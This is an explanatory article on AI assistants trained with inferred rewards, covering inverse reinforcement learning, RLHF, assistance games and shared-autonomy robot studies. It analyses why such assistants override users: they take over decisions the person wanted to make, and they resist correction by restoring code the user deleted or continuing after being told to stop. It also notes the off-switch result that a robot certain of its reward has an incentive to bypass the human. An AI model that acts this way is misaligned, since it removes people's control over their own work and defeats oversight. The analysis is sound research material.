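# Assistants trained on an inferred reward, and why they can override the people they help

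## What is an inferred reward, and what counts as overriding a person's goals?

An AI assistant is a program that acts for a person or alongside one, and it usually has to work from an estimate of what the person wants. Coding assistants are a familiar case. Suppose a programmer types the opening lines of a function that should remove duplicates from a list of customers. The assistant proposes the remaining forty lines, she skims and accepts them, and the code runs. Later she notices that the customers no longer stand in the order in which they signed up, and she needed that order. The code is competent, but it solves a neighbouring problem. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, begin with complaints of this sort. Programmers accept a large block and then spend time repairing the one part that rests on a wrong assumption, and realistic code may still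 solve a problem other than the one the user meant. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind today's coding assistants.)

Ellis and colleagues blame the way developers build assistants, including training them on an inferred reward. That phrase comes from reinforcement learning, which describes an agent (here the assistant) that acts in steps. At each step the agent is in some state, such as the text of the program so far, and takes an action, such as proposing a continuation. Its policy gives each action a probability in each state. A reward function gives each state or action a number, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, largely by trial and error, to maximize the sum of those numbers over time, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less. $Q(s,a)$ is the sum an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well from then on.

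An inferred reward is an estimate of a number that tracks what a person prefers. Designers derive it from what people do, from their ratings and comparisons, or from their instructions. A designer can write down the reward function for chess, such as one point for a win, but nobody can write one down for helping a person. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) notes that an assistant rarely has access to a number that tracks people's preferences, if a consistent one exists at all, so it has to infer one.

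### Two ways to infer a reward

One way to infer a person's reward function is to work backwards from their behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) gave this problem its standard form in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal and looked for a reward function that makes it so. They also showed that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since no action is then better than another. To choose among the candidates, they added heuristics that prefer a reward function under which the observed policy is clearly better than the alternatives.

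People also slip, and a method that assumes perfect choices will misread every slip. Later work therefore assumes a Boltzmann-rational person, who chooses better actions exponentially more often:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better action. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that the person chooses at random when $\beta = 0$ and always picks the best action in the limit of infinite $\beta$. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) uses the same formula for a person who is still learning what is good for them, but replaces the true reward with the person's current estimate of it.

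Suppose the programmer's assistant initially assigns equal probability to two goals, one in which the order of the customers matters and one in which it does not. If order matters, writing a loop is worth 2 and converting the list to a set (a structure that drops duplicates but forgets the order) is worth 0. If it does not matter, the set is worth 2 and the loop 1. She starts to write a loop. With $\beta = 1$, a person who cares about order would do this with probability 0.88, and one who does not would do it with probability 0.27. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of $0.88/(0.88+0.27)$, or about 0.77, that order matters. With $\beta = 3$ the same loop gives 0.95, and with $\beta = 0$ the probability stays at 0.5.

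So the same keystrokes can justify a confident assistant or a hesitant one, depending on $\beta$, a number the programmer never supplied. Assuming that people are very reliable can cause errors. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) varied their equivalent of $\beta$ in a simulated task in which a teacher steered a robot across a grid to show it where the rewards lay. The robot's errors about the reward hurt its performance least at intermediate values. At very low values it learned nothing from the demonstration. At very high values many different reward functions predicted the same path, so the teacher couldn't show the robot which one was right. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* denies that any setting of $\beta$ captures how people really go wrong.

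The other common way is to ask for comparisons. Annotators see two outputs, $x$ and $y$, and mark the better one. Developers then train a network, the reward model, to give each output a score $r$ such that

$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \sigma(r(x) - r(y)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the Boltzmann model again, for a choice between two options with $\beta$ set to 1. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is $e^{r(x)} / (e^{r(x)} + e^{r(y)})$, which equals $\sigma(r(x) - r(y))$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. If the network scores one answer 2.0 and another 0.5, it predicts that annotators will prefer the first with probability $\sigma(1.5)$, about 0.82. If the annotator does prefer it, the usual training penalty (the negative logarithm of the predicted probability) is small, about 0.20. If the annotator prefers the other answer, the penalty is about 1.70,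 and training pushes the two scores towards each other. Only the difference between the scores affects the prediction, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same probability.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such a network as the reward and trains the assistant to produce outputs that score highly. According to Ellis and colleagues, Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model alongside an agent in 2017, and others then applied the method to language models. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), comparison-based training assumes that every option has some hidden value for the person, who perceives that value with some distortion.

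Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat demonstrations and comparisons as the same kind of evidence. In both cases the person chooses from a set of options, and the assistant infers which reward function would make that choice likely. They extend the idea to a person who pushes a robot away or turns it off. On this reading, an objection is evidence about the reward, provided the assistant can still learn from it.

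### Assistance games

That proviso separates two designs. In one, the assistant fits a reward to past evidence and then maximises that reward. In the other, the assistant keeps learning while it helps.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) gives an early formal version of the design in which an assistant learns while helping. A person picks a goal from a finite list, perhaps a dish to cook or a folder to open. The assistant sees everything the person does but never the goal, and it receives the same reward as the person. The two take turns, and the assistant may do nothing on its turn. The approach substantially reduced people's effort in two game-like environments with human subjects and in a desktop tool that offered shortcuts to the folder it predicted. But some of the paper's strongest mathematical guarantees concern a restricted version in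 which the person ignores unhelpful offers without penalty and the assistant can never do harm, assumptions that rule out most of what would count as an override.

Fern and colleagues also modelled the person as a fixed pattern of behaviour, part of the assistant's surroundings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead made the person a second player. Their model, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is now usually called an assistance game. The two players act in the same environment, see each other's actions, and receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $a^H$ is the person's action and $a^R$ the assistant's. The parameter $\theta$ describes what the person wants. Only the person knows it; the assistant starts with a probability for each possible value. In the cooking example of *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*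 (2018), $\theta$ is the recipe the person has in mind, and both players get a reward of 1 if they make that dish.

The assistant's fixed objective in this game is to maximize the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. It does not adopt the person's desires as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should not end up wanting coffee itself. Both players gain when the assistant understands $\theta$, so the person has a reason to teach and the assistant has a reason to learn.

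Fitting a reward and then maximising it is a two-phase special case of the game. The person demonstrates in the learning phase, and then the assistant acts alone in the deployment phase. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. The person can make two items, while the assistant can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

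Suppose a person has $\theta = 0.49$, so she slightly prefers staples. If she does what is best for her at that moment, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. An assistant that treats this as expert behaviour learns only that $\theta$ is below one half. It acts on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she had made one of each, worth 1.00, the assistant would have estimated $\theta$ at one half and made 50 of each, worth 50. Giving up 0.02 in her demonstration would have gained her 4.1 from the assistant's production. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions in the grid task, simulated teachers who chose their demonstrations to inform the robot did better than teachers who simply collected reward.

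In the example, the assistant gets no further evidence during deployment, so it can do no better than act as if the average estimate were true. In the full game, the person keeps acting and each action is still evidence, so the assistant may do better by waiting for another one. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses the full game, with a robot that updates its probabilities after every human action in a shared block-building task.

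An assistant in an assistance game still has to infer a reward. Ellis and colleagues describe learning from preferences as a special case of the game, in which the person's actions serve only to inform the assistant. The mathematics also overstates how well real pairs would do, because the optimal strategies assume that the person and the assistant can agree beforehand on how to interpret each other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that this is infeasible in practice.

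### Three kinds of override

An assistant overrides a person when it makes a decision that the person would have made differently or wanted to make themselves. This can happen because the assistant pursues the wrong goal, pursues the right goal but makes a decision the person wanted to make, or resists correction.

The assistant lost the sign-up order because it pursued the wrong goal. It had wrongly estimated that order did not matter to the programmer. Better evidence about what the programmer wanted would have prevented the error.

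Now suppose the estimate is right, and the assistant knows she wants one record per customer, in sign-up order. Two records share an email address but have different names, so somebody has to choose which to keep. The assistant keeps the older one. She would have made the same choice, but she wanted to make it herself, perhaps because she is responsible for the data. The assistant has taken that decision from her, even though she has no objection to the output.

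Formally, this is also a case of pursuing the wrong goal. The reward function in an assistance game takes both players' actions as inputs, so it could award a point whenever she makes the choice herself, and an assistant that left out that point would have misestimated her reward. But a reward model that scores finished code has no input that could show who made the choice. Developers could make it arbitrarily accurate about code without fixing the problem, so it seems worth distinguishing the two kinds of override.

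An assistant resists correction when it persists after the person objects. For example, the programmer deletes the new lines and the assistant puts them back, or she tells it to stop and it carries on. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model this as a robot's choice between acting at once, announcing its plan and waiting for permission, and switching itself off. They show that a robot that takes its reward function for granted has an incentive to bypass the person unless that person never makes mistakes.

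A log of accepted suggestions is poor evidence of any of these, since the programmer in the opening example accepted the block that failed her. To detect a wrong goal, a researcher has to compare the result with what the person would have asked for. A researcher can detect a taken decision only by finding out whether the person wanted to make it, and can detect resistance only by looking at what the assistant does after someone objects.

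### The claim of Ellis and colleagues

Ellis and colleagues write that developers usually build assistants by fine-tuning a model (training it further) with reinforcement learning on an inferred reward, or by training it to imitate expert humans. They say these methods "often encourage agents to complete tasks on their own rather than truly assisting" people to attain their objectives. The abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, repeats this criticism almost word for word.

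This is a hypothesis, and their experiments do not test the part about inferred rewards. They compared their remedy, an assistant trained to complete only the predictable parts of a program, with off-the-shelf models and with models fine-tuned to reproduce stretches of existing code. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reinforcement learning on an inferred reward. The hypothesis also covers imitation, so evidence that assistants in general do too much would not show that inferred rewards are the cause.

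The criticism of assistants trained on an inferred reward includes two separate claims. One is that the estimated reward is often wrong, and the other is that even a correct estimate can leave out the person's part in deciding. Whether current language-model agents overstep for either reason is a separate causal question. An agent might delete the wrong file because the instruction was ambiguous, or because it copies a habit from its training text. The cleanest test would train the same model with and without reinforcement learning on an inferred reward, give both versions to people with decisions of their own to make, and count how many of those decisions each version leaves to them.

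## Why does the assistant finish the task when the person should decide?

Take the programmer who has two records for one customer. Suppose she wants either A, which keeps the older record, or B, which keeps the newer one. The assistant can write the code for its best guess or leave the choice to her. Finished code that does what she wants is worth 10 to her. Finished code that does the other thing is worth −6, because she has to find the mistake and undo it. If she does the work alone she gets what she wants, but the effort costs her 3, so working alone is worth 7. (The assistant could also ask her, which might beat both options, but the mistake is easier to see with only two.)

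If the assistant's best guess is A, with probability $p$, then finishing A is worth on average

$$10p - 6(1-p) = 16p - 6$$

At $p = 0.8$, when the assistant guesses right four times out of five, that comes to 6.8. This is slightly less than 7, so the assistant should leave the choice to her. The break-even point is $p = 0.8125$, where $16p - 6 = 7$. Because the margin is only 0.2, a small distortion in the calculation is enough to reverse the answer.

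### Four routes to taking over

The crudest distortion is to pick the most likely goal and plan as though it were certain. Finishing A then looks worth 10, compared with 7 for letting the programmer decide, so the assistant goes ahead. It would also go ahead at $p = 0.5$, where finishing is worth 2 on average and the programmer loses 5 as a result. Any system that infers a single goal and passes it to a separate planner has this flaw, because the planner never receives the probability.

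The assistant can also take over wrongly when it has the right probability, if its reward omits the time it takes to undo wrong code. If right code scores 10 and wrong code scores 0, finishing at a probability of 0.8 looks worth 8. The break-even point falls from 0.8125 to 0.7, so the assistant finishes the task between those two probabilities, when it should leave the choice to her. A pass/fail test is a reward of this kind, because it scores the code before she spends time undoing the wrong version.

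Overconfidence does more damage in this example. Suppose the assistant assigns probability 0.9 to A in cases where A is right only 70% of the time. It estimates that finishing is worth 8.4 when the true value is 5.2, so she loses 1.8 on average each time it finishes instead of leaving the choice to her. A wrong value of $\beta$, one of several possible causes of a wrong estimate, could produce an error of this size. The loop she typed in the earlier example gave a probability of 0.77 or 0.95, depending on $\beta$. With the payoffs here, an assistant at 0.77 should leave the choice to her and an assistant at 0.95 should finish.

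An assistant can take over even when it makes no mistake about A and B. Suppose it assigns its answer a probability of 0.9 and is calibrated, so it is right in nine out of ten such cases. Finishing is worth 8.4 and leaving the choice is worth 7, so on outcomes alone the assistant should finish. But that reward does not depend on who picked the record. If making the choice herself is worth $v$ to the person, leaving it to her is worth $7 + v$, and finishing is an error only if $v$ is greater than 1.4. The effort that the assistant saves her is worth 3, so if $v$ is greater than 3, the assistant should leave the choice to her even when it is certain of the answer.

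With an outcome-only reward, better prediction leads to more takeovers. The assistant leaves the choice to her at 0.8 but makes it for her at 0.9, however much the choice matters to her. A developer who responds to overrides by improving the goal inference would fix the other three errors but could make this one more frequent. Not every takeover is an override, though. Few programmers want to name every loop variable, and where $v$ is close to zero, an assistant that finishes at 0.9 is helping.

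In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) give a physical example of the same gap. A person wants to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could clear a path so that the person can walk, or it could carry the person to the other end. The person arrives either way, so a reward for arriving would be the same in both cases. Du and colleagues write that either solution may be more appropriate, depending on the context, and that nobody has clearly defined the boundary between assisting with a task and solving it for someone.

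### What happens when only finished work earns a score

Reinforcement learning can push an assistant towards finishing, even if it never calculates any of this explicitly, when developers score only finished work. If a training run awards 10 for the right program, −6 for the wrong one, and 0 for stopping at the choice between A and B, because an incomplete program does nothing yet, then finishing has a higher expected score than stopping when $16p - 6 > 0$, or $p > 0.375$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the right program. With only two options, the better guess always has a probability of at least 0.5, so finishing always has the higher expected score. If wrong programs also score 0, this is true for any probability of success above zero.

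The training algorithm samples many attempts and makes the ones that score above average more likely. Suppose $p = 0.8$ and the assistant stops in half of its attempts and finishes in the other half. The finished attempts average 6.8 and the stopped ones score 0, so the overall average is 3.4. Each round of training therefore makes finishing a little more likely, until the assistant hardly ever stops. The programmer would have completed the stopped programs herself and got 7 from each, but the scoring ended before she could.

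Developers could let each attempt continue until she is done. Stopping would then earn 7 and finishing 6.8, and the same algorithm would teach the assistant to stop. To evaluate assistants, Ellis and colleagues built a coding environment that works this way. After every suggestion, a simulated programmer accepts it, rejects it or declares the program finished, and otherwise keeps typing. Training in such an environment would need a real or simulated person to continue from every point where the assistant stopped, and training with a simulated person would be only as good as the simulation. Scoring the final program would still leave out $v$.

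How strongly the assistant is pushed to finish the task depends on what developers show their annotators. If annotators see drafts that stop where the person has a real choice to make, and prefer them, the reward model will learn to score such drafts well. If annotators compare only finished answers, the reward model has no examples of good stopping places to learn from.

Assistants trained by imitation, without a reward, have a version of the same problem. A finished program doesn't show where its author paused to decide something, so a model trained to reproduce it learns to continue past those points without stopping. The hard part of Ellis and colleagues' method is choosing how much of a human-written text the assistant should learn to complete.

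### Would a correct reward solve the problem?

Someone who trusts reward maximisation can answer that all four errors lie in what the assistant maximises, or in the probabilities it uses. The programmer's full reward would be something like

$$R = \text{value of the result} - \text{effort} - \text{cost of correction} + v \cdot D$$

where $D$ is 1 if she makes the choice and 0 if the assistant does. Take the calibrated assistant at 0.9 and let $v$ be 2. Leaving the choice to her is now worth 9, finishing is worth 8.4, and an assistant that maximises $R$ leaves it to her. On this view the fault is in the estimate, and there is nothing wrong with maximisation.

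The reply seems mathematically right to the extent that a single number can express what she wants. It also guards against doing too little, an error that critics of takeover can overlook. If she doesn't care who picks the record and the assistant is right 95% of the time, leaving the work to her leaves her 2.2 worse off on average. A correct reward would avoid that loss, whereas a blanket rule to hold back would impose it every time.

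But the reply implies that no reward over outcomes can be correct, since a reward model whose only input is finished code can't compute $D$. A developer who accepts the reply has to change the reward's input.

The reply also means that $v$ must be inferred, and it differs between people and between one person's decisions: the programmer may care a great deal about making decisions on customer data and not at all about making those on indentation. Her behaviour afterwards may be weak evidence of $v$. Suppose deciding is worth 4 to her, so that leaving the choice to her would have been worth 11. The assistant instead finishes A, which is right and worth 10. She would rather have decided, but deleting correct code to make the same choice by hand would achieve little, so she accepts it. A developer who treats acceptances as approval will train the assistant to do the same again. And if the assistant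 always goes first, it never observes which decisions she would have insisted on making.

Both sides can agree that a reward built from finished work alone leaves something out, and they disagree mainly about how to fix it. Someone who thinks $v$ can be estimated will try to build a fuller reward, while someone who doubts it will look for an objective that needs no inferred reward. A middle position is to keep the assistant uncertain about $v$ so that it holds back, and the off-switch game tests whether uncertainty has that effect.

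### A robot's share of control

Roboticists encountered this problem well before language models could write code. In shared control, also called shared autonomy, a person steers a robot arm or a vehicle, and the machine adjusts the commands to help reach a goal that it usually has to guess from the steering. These systems use no annotators or reward model, so they are more relevant to the choice between A and B than to the argument about training.

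Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that a wide range of earlier methods come down to a weighted average:

$$(1-\alpha)\,U + \alpha P$$

Here $U$ is the position the person commands, $P$ is the position the robot predicts it should take next, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the robot's share of control. They proposed that $\alpha$ should depend on the robot's confidence in its guess. In their experiment, confidence was $\max(0,\, 1 - d/D_{\max})$, where $d$ is the distance to the predicted object and $D_{\max}$ is the distance at which confidence reaches zero. If $D_{\max}$ is 40 centimetres, a distance of 10 centimetres gives a confidence of 0.75, even if the person wants a different object.

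Eight students steered a robot arm with their body movements towards one of two objects on a table. The experimenters always asked for the farther object. They gave the robot the right goal in half of the trials. In the other half, the robot predicted whichever object was closest, so it was wrong until the student had moved clearly towards the other one. Each student tried a timid mode and an aggressive mode. In the timid mode, the robot took more control as its confidence rose, but never full control. In the aggressive mode, it took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold.

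A task took about 28 seconds on average, and a wrong guess added 30.1 seconds. That is a measured cost of undoing, and it fell more heavily on people in the aggressive mode. When the robot was right and the object was hard to reach, every student was faster with the aggressive mode. When it was right and the object was easy to reach, the two modes took about the same time. Over all trials the aggressive mode was 19.4 seconds slower, but the robot was wrong half the time by design. Dragan and Srinivasa calculated that aggressive assistance would be the more efficient mode overall only if the robot were wrong in less than 16% of cases. (In the A-or-B example the break-even error rate is 18.75%, which is close to that figure by accident.)

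When the robot arm set off towards the wrong object, the students quickly moved against it, which lowered the robot's confidence and gave them back control. They could object halfway because the arm moved slowly and in plain view, whereas a block of forty finished lines arrives all at once. Even with the arm, some students followed the robot's motion without realising they were no longer in control, because its movements matched what they had intended.

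### Taking over spoils the evidence

When a machine takes more control, it can also become harder to tell what the person wants. Dragan and Srinivasa found that students steered less precisely in the aggressive mode, and that their goal was then harder to predict from their movements.

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, describe a feedback loop that leads to overconfidence. A common shortcut is to predict the person's goal from where the robot arm started and where it is now. But if the robot helped to move the arm, its own movement towards the canteen counts as evidence that the person wants the canteen. The robot becomes more confident, helps more, and becomes more confident again. They broke the loop by computing each goal's probability from the person's inputs alone. An assistant that treats code it wrote as evidence of the programmer's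 intentions would risk the same loop.

In an extreme case simulated by Du and colleagues, a person tried to reach a goal square on a grid while an assistant that had to infer the goal moved heavy blocks out of the way. When the person was walled in at the centre and the assistant considered only two possible goals, one of them correct, the person always reached the goal. When the assistant treated every square as a possible goal, the person succeeded in only 50% of trials. In the failures, the assistant had pushed a block onto the true goal. The person then waited next to the block and took no further action that could reveal the mistake, so the assistant never corrected it.

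### Did people prefer the faster assistant?

Javdani and colleagues designed their robot to avoid treating one guess as certain. It keeps a probability $b(g)$ for each goal $g$ and chooses the action $a$ with the lowest expected cost over all of them:

$$Q(b,a,u) = \sum_g b(g)\, Q_g(x,a,u)$$

Here $x$ is the robot's state, $u$ is the person's input, and $Q_g$ is the remaining cost if $g$ is the goal, so lower is better. If moving forward brings the hand closer to every object on the table, the robot moves forward without knowing which one the person wants. A coding assistant could similarly write the part of the program that A and B have in common.

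Solving the full problem exactly is intractable, so Javdani and colleagues used an approximation called hindsight optimisation, which assumes the robot will learn the person's true goal at the next step. They also evaluated each move as if the person would then stop steering and the robot would complete the task alone, although in practice the person kept steering and the robot kept recalculating.

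Ten people with experience in robotics used this system and a blending system based on Dragan and Srinivasa's to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. With the new system they finished faster (p = 0.006) and steered less (p = 0.021), and they noticed that it was quicker. Javdani and colleagues asked which system they preferred, on a scale from 1 for blending to 7 for the new one, and the mean answer was 2.90. They also rated how much they would like to use each system, giving blending 4.90 out of 7 and the new one 4.10. With only ten people, none of these preferences was statistically significant, so the study gives no evidence that they preferred the faster system and a hint that they may have preferred blending. They reported feeling more in control with blending. One participant said they were a little faster with the new system after some practice, but disliked feeling that the robot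 had a mind of its own.

This result matters to the argument about a correct reward because the robot's cost function already penalised departing from the person's command, yet some participants still found themselves pushing against the robot. The penalty may have been too small. The robot's forecast may also have weakened it, because the forecast included no further commands from the person that the robot could override. Javdani and colleagues suggest changing the cost function to avoid behaviour that people dislike and learning it separately for each person, as a defender of reward maximisation would. Their data also show why one setting would not suit everyone. Some participants who liked the new system let it do most of the work and steered only enough to point it at the right object. Those who preferred blending often steered against the new system, although one of them, whose movements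 the paper plots in detail, still finished faster with it.

Speed does matter to people. In Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment, preferences followed completion times fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.66. The exceptions were mostly students who felt strongly about a mode even where the time difference was modest. Some strongly preferred the timid mode when the robot was wrong on a hard task, and others strongly preferred the aggressive mode when it was right. On easy tasks with a correct guess, opinions split, and some students chose the slightly slower timid mode because they felt more in control. Dragan and Srinivasa used task difficulty to reconcile two earlier studies that seemed to conflict. In one, users preferred full autonomy on a complex planning problem where it saved a lot of time. In the other, they preferred manual control on grasping tasks where autonomy saved little time.

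The experimenters told these participants which object to pick up, so their complaints about control were about how the arm moved. The programmer's objection is about which record to keep, and a study that assigns the goal can't measure how much people value making that kind of decision. They might value it more or less than control over the arm's path.

### Deference from outside the reward

In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) used reinforcement learning to train a software copilot to help people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the pilot fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The copilot could not see the flags. It received the pilot's commands along with readings such as speed and tilt, and had to learn what the commands revealed about the landing site. Its reward contained nothing for obeying the pilot, only penalties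 for speed and tilt, a large bonus for landing in the right place, and a large penalty for crashing or flying out of bounds.

An agent that only maximised this reward would always take the action with the highest estimated value, whatever the pilot pressed. To prevent this, Reddy and colleagues had the copilot execute the action closest to the pilot's command among those above a minimum value. A tolerance sets that minimum, and ranges from 0, which gives the copilot full control, to 1, which gives the pilot full control. If the worst available action is worth 0 and the best is worth 10, a tolerance of 0.6 admits every action worth at least 4. They justified the rule by its effect on steering, not by the value of being in charge. People steer by watching what their commands do, and they steer worse when those commands keep being overridden.

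All 12 participants landed successfully more often and crashed less often with the copilot than without it. Together, they landed more often than the copilot did alone, but they also crashed more often. Reddy and colleagues measured landings and crashes but did not compare completion times, so the experiment can't show whether people liked a faster assistant. The participants' main complaints were that the copilot was inconsistent and that it stabilised the craft too aggressively, which slowed the descent.

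Reddy and colleagues also had to decide how the copilot should respond when a participant pressed no key. In that case, the tolerance dropped to 0 and the copilot took over completely. A pilot who wanted the engines off for a moment would therefore have lost control, so the experimenters added a key for choosing to leave the engines off. A similar ambiguity arises with coding assistants, since a programmer who stops typing may be waiting for help or thinking.

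Four people then flew a real quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors. They had to land it on a pad with its camera facing one of four objects, and only they knew which one. Any key they pressed overrode the copilot, which flew the drone whenever they pressed nothing. They rarely reached the pad without help. With the copilot, they first turned the drone towards the right object and then left the flying to the copilot, and Reddy and colleagues report a clear improvement. The person chose which object the camera faced, the one decision the copilot had no means of making. The designers knew in advance to leave that decision to the person, but an assistant that writes code usually lacks that information.

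Later work suggests that people prefer this sort of help to none. In *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020), a copilot with no knowledge of the task assisted people in a lander game, and every participant rated it more favourably than a placebo. This comparison doesn't show whether they would have liked a less assertive copilot even more.

Reddy and colleagues found in simulation that the best tolerance depended on the pilot. It was 0 for a pilot that only signalled a direction, and about 0.5 for pilots that reacted slowly or pressed wrong keys. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, likewise concluded that the division of control should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on the particular user. *User-customizable Shared Control* (2024) avoids inferring how operators want to divide control with a robot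 arm by letting them view and edit the settings directly in virtual reality.

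## How does the inferred reward go wrong, and what does optimisation do to the error?

An overconfident assistant will finish work it should have left to the person. If it is overconfident only because it has seen too little of her behaviour, more data will correct this. But some errors remain however long it watches, because the same behaviour fits many rewards, and the assistant has to assume something about how people make mistakes in order to choose among them. An assistant that searches for the action with the highest estimated reward also tends to find actions whose reward it has overestimated.

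### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding the same constant to each does not change which action is best. Watching the person in many different environments can remove other ambiguities if she always acts optimally. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an ambiguity that more watching cannot remove, which arises when the assistant does not know how rational the person is.

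Armstrong and Mindermann explain her behaviour using a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, biases and bad habits. The assistant sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. They assume that the assistant knows this policy perfectly, so it can learn nothing more by observing her.

Suppose a programmer could write a test for each function she finishes but never does. At least three explanations fit her behaviour.

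| Planner | Reward for skipping | Reward for writing | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the higher reward | 1 | −1 | Leave tests out |
| Takes the action with the lower reward | −1 | 1 | Write the tests for her |
| Skips, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Either |

The planner in the second row is an anti-planner. In general, Armstrong and Mindermann define $-p$ by $-p(R) = p(-R)$, so that

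$$-p(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R)$$

The minus signs cancel in every environment, and watching her work on other projects would not help.

A milder version of the second row is common, although nobody believes that a programmer reliably seeks out what she likes least. She may want tests but put them off because a deadline is close. An assistant that assumed she was rational would leave out tests she wants, while one that assumed she was procrastinating would add tests she may have good reasons to skip. Her behaviour alone doesn't show which assistant would be overriding her.

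Hedging has limited value here. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss. In the example, doing the wrong thing gives a loss of 2, and tossing a coin gives an average loss of 1 whether she likes tests or hates them.

Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not rule out wrong ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward together. A program for the anti-planner and its reversed reward needs only two extra minus signs, so it is about as short as the original. Some useless explanations are close to the shortest possible. One gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate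 reward. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and this one contains little else. It also implies that she never makes a mistake, so an assistant that adopted it would assume she wanted to make her typos.

How much this matters depends on whether a sensible explanation is much longer than the useless ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and give informal arguments. A sensible explanation of a person has to state how strong each bias is, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and sometimes in the same person between occasions.

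They conclude that inferring rewards requires what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are plausible and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they presumably share such assumptions. The Boltzmann-rational model is also a normative assumption. It assumes that people are more likely to take better actions, which rules out the anti-planner from the start. Since some assumption is unavoidable, it matters how wrong it can be before the inferred reward becomes useless.

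### How much harm does a slightly wrong model of the person do?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which wrong assumptions about how a person behaves are harmless for a learner with unlimited data. An assumption is harmless if the learner still infers a reward equivalent to the person's own. They use two standards of equivalence. The weak one requires the same policies to be best under both rewards, and the strict one requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

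A learner that assumes perfect choices is not guaranteed to meet either standard if the person deviates from them at all. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rationality finds the right optimal policies as long as the person takes every action some of the time and the best actions most often, however she chooses among the rest. It recovers the full ranking of policies only if she really is Boltzmann-rational, though its value of $\beta$ can be wrong.

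A wrong $\beta$ changes only the size of the inferred differences, so that last result is consistent with the earlier example, in which the assistant's confidence depended on $\beta$. If a person with $\beta = 1$ values one action 2 more than another, a learner that assumes $\beta = 3$ will infer a difference of two thirds. The learner still ranks the actions correctly, but an assistant that compares this difference with a fixed penalty, such as one for taking up the person's time, can make the wrong choice. It can also still be overconfident when it has only a few keystrokes to go on.

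People who err systematically can break even the weak condition. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person in a grid who looks only a few steps ahead, so she walks to a nearby reward without considering a distant one. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rationality infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. In simulations of random environments and of driving, this false assumption did far more damage than the irrationality itself. Some irrational people were even easier to learn from than rational ones, provided the learner had an accurate model of their errors.

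Skalse and Abate (2022) showed that the standard models need exactly the right discount rate (how much less later rewards count) and an exactly right account of what each action does to the environment. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they prove that getting these nearly right does not guarantee a nearly right reward, contrary to what they had presumed. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies identically. If there is any error in the learner's discount rate or its account of what actions do, the distance cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, which they regard as very large.

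The cause is a bonus added to the reward at every step. Each state $s$ has a number $\Phi(s)$, and the bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount rate. At that discount rate the bonuses cancel along any path, so they don't affect behaviour. But if a reward built with $\gamma = 0.99$ is evaluated at a discount rate of 0.98, $0.01\,\Phi(s')$ is left over at every step. If $\Phi(s')$ is 1,000, the remainder is 10, enough to outweigh a true reward of 1.

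They also prove that an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour can produce an almost maximal error in the inferred reward. This holds for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward, including the Boltzmann model. It can happen, for example, when a person is nearly indifferent, because she then behaves almost exactly like someone with equally faint but opposite preferences. The error may then do her very little harm and still count as almost maximal, because the distance measure ignores how much is at stake.

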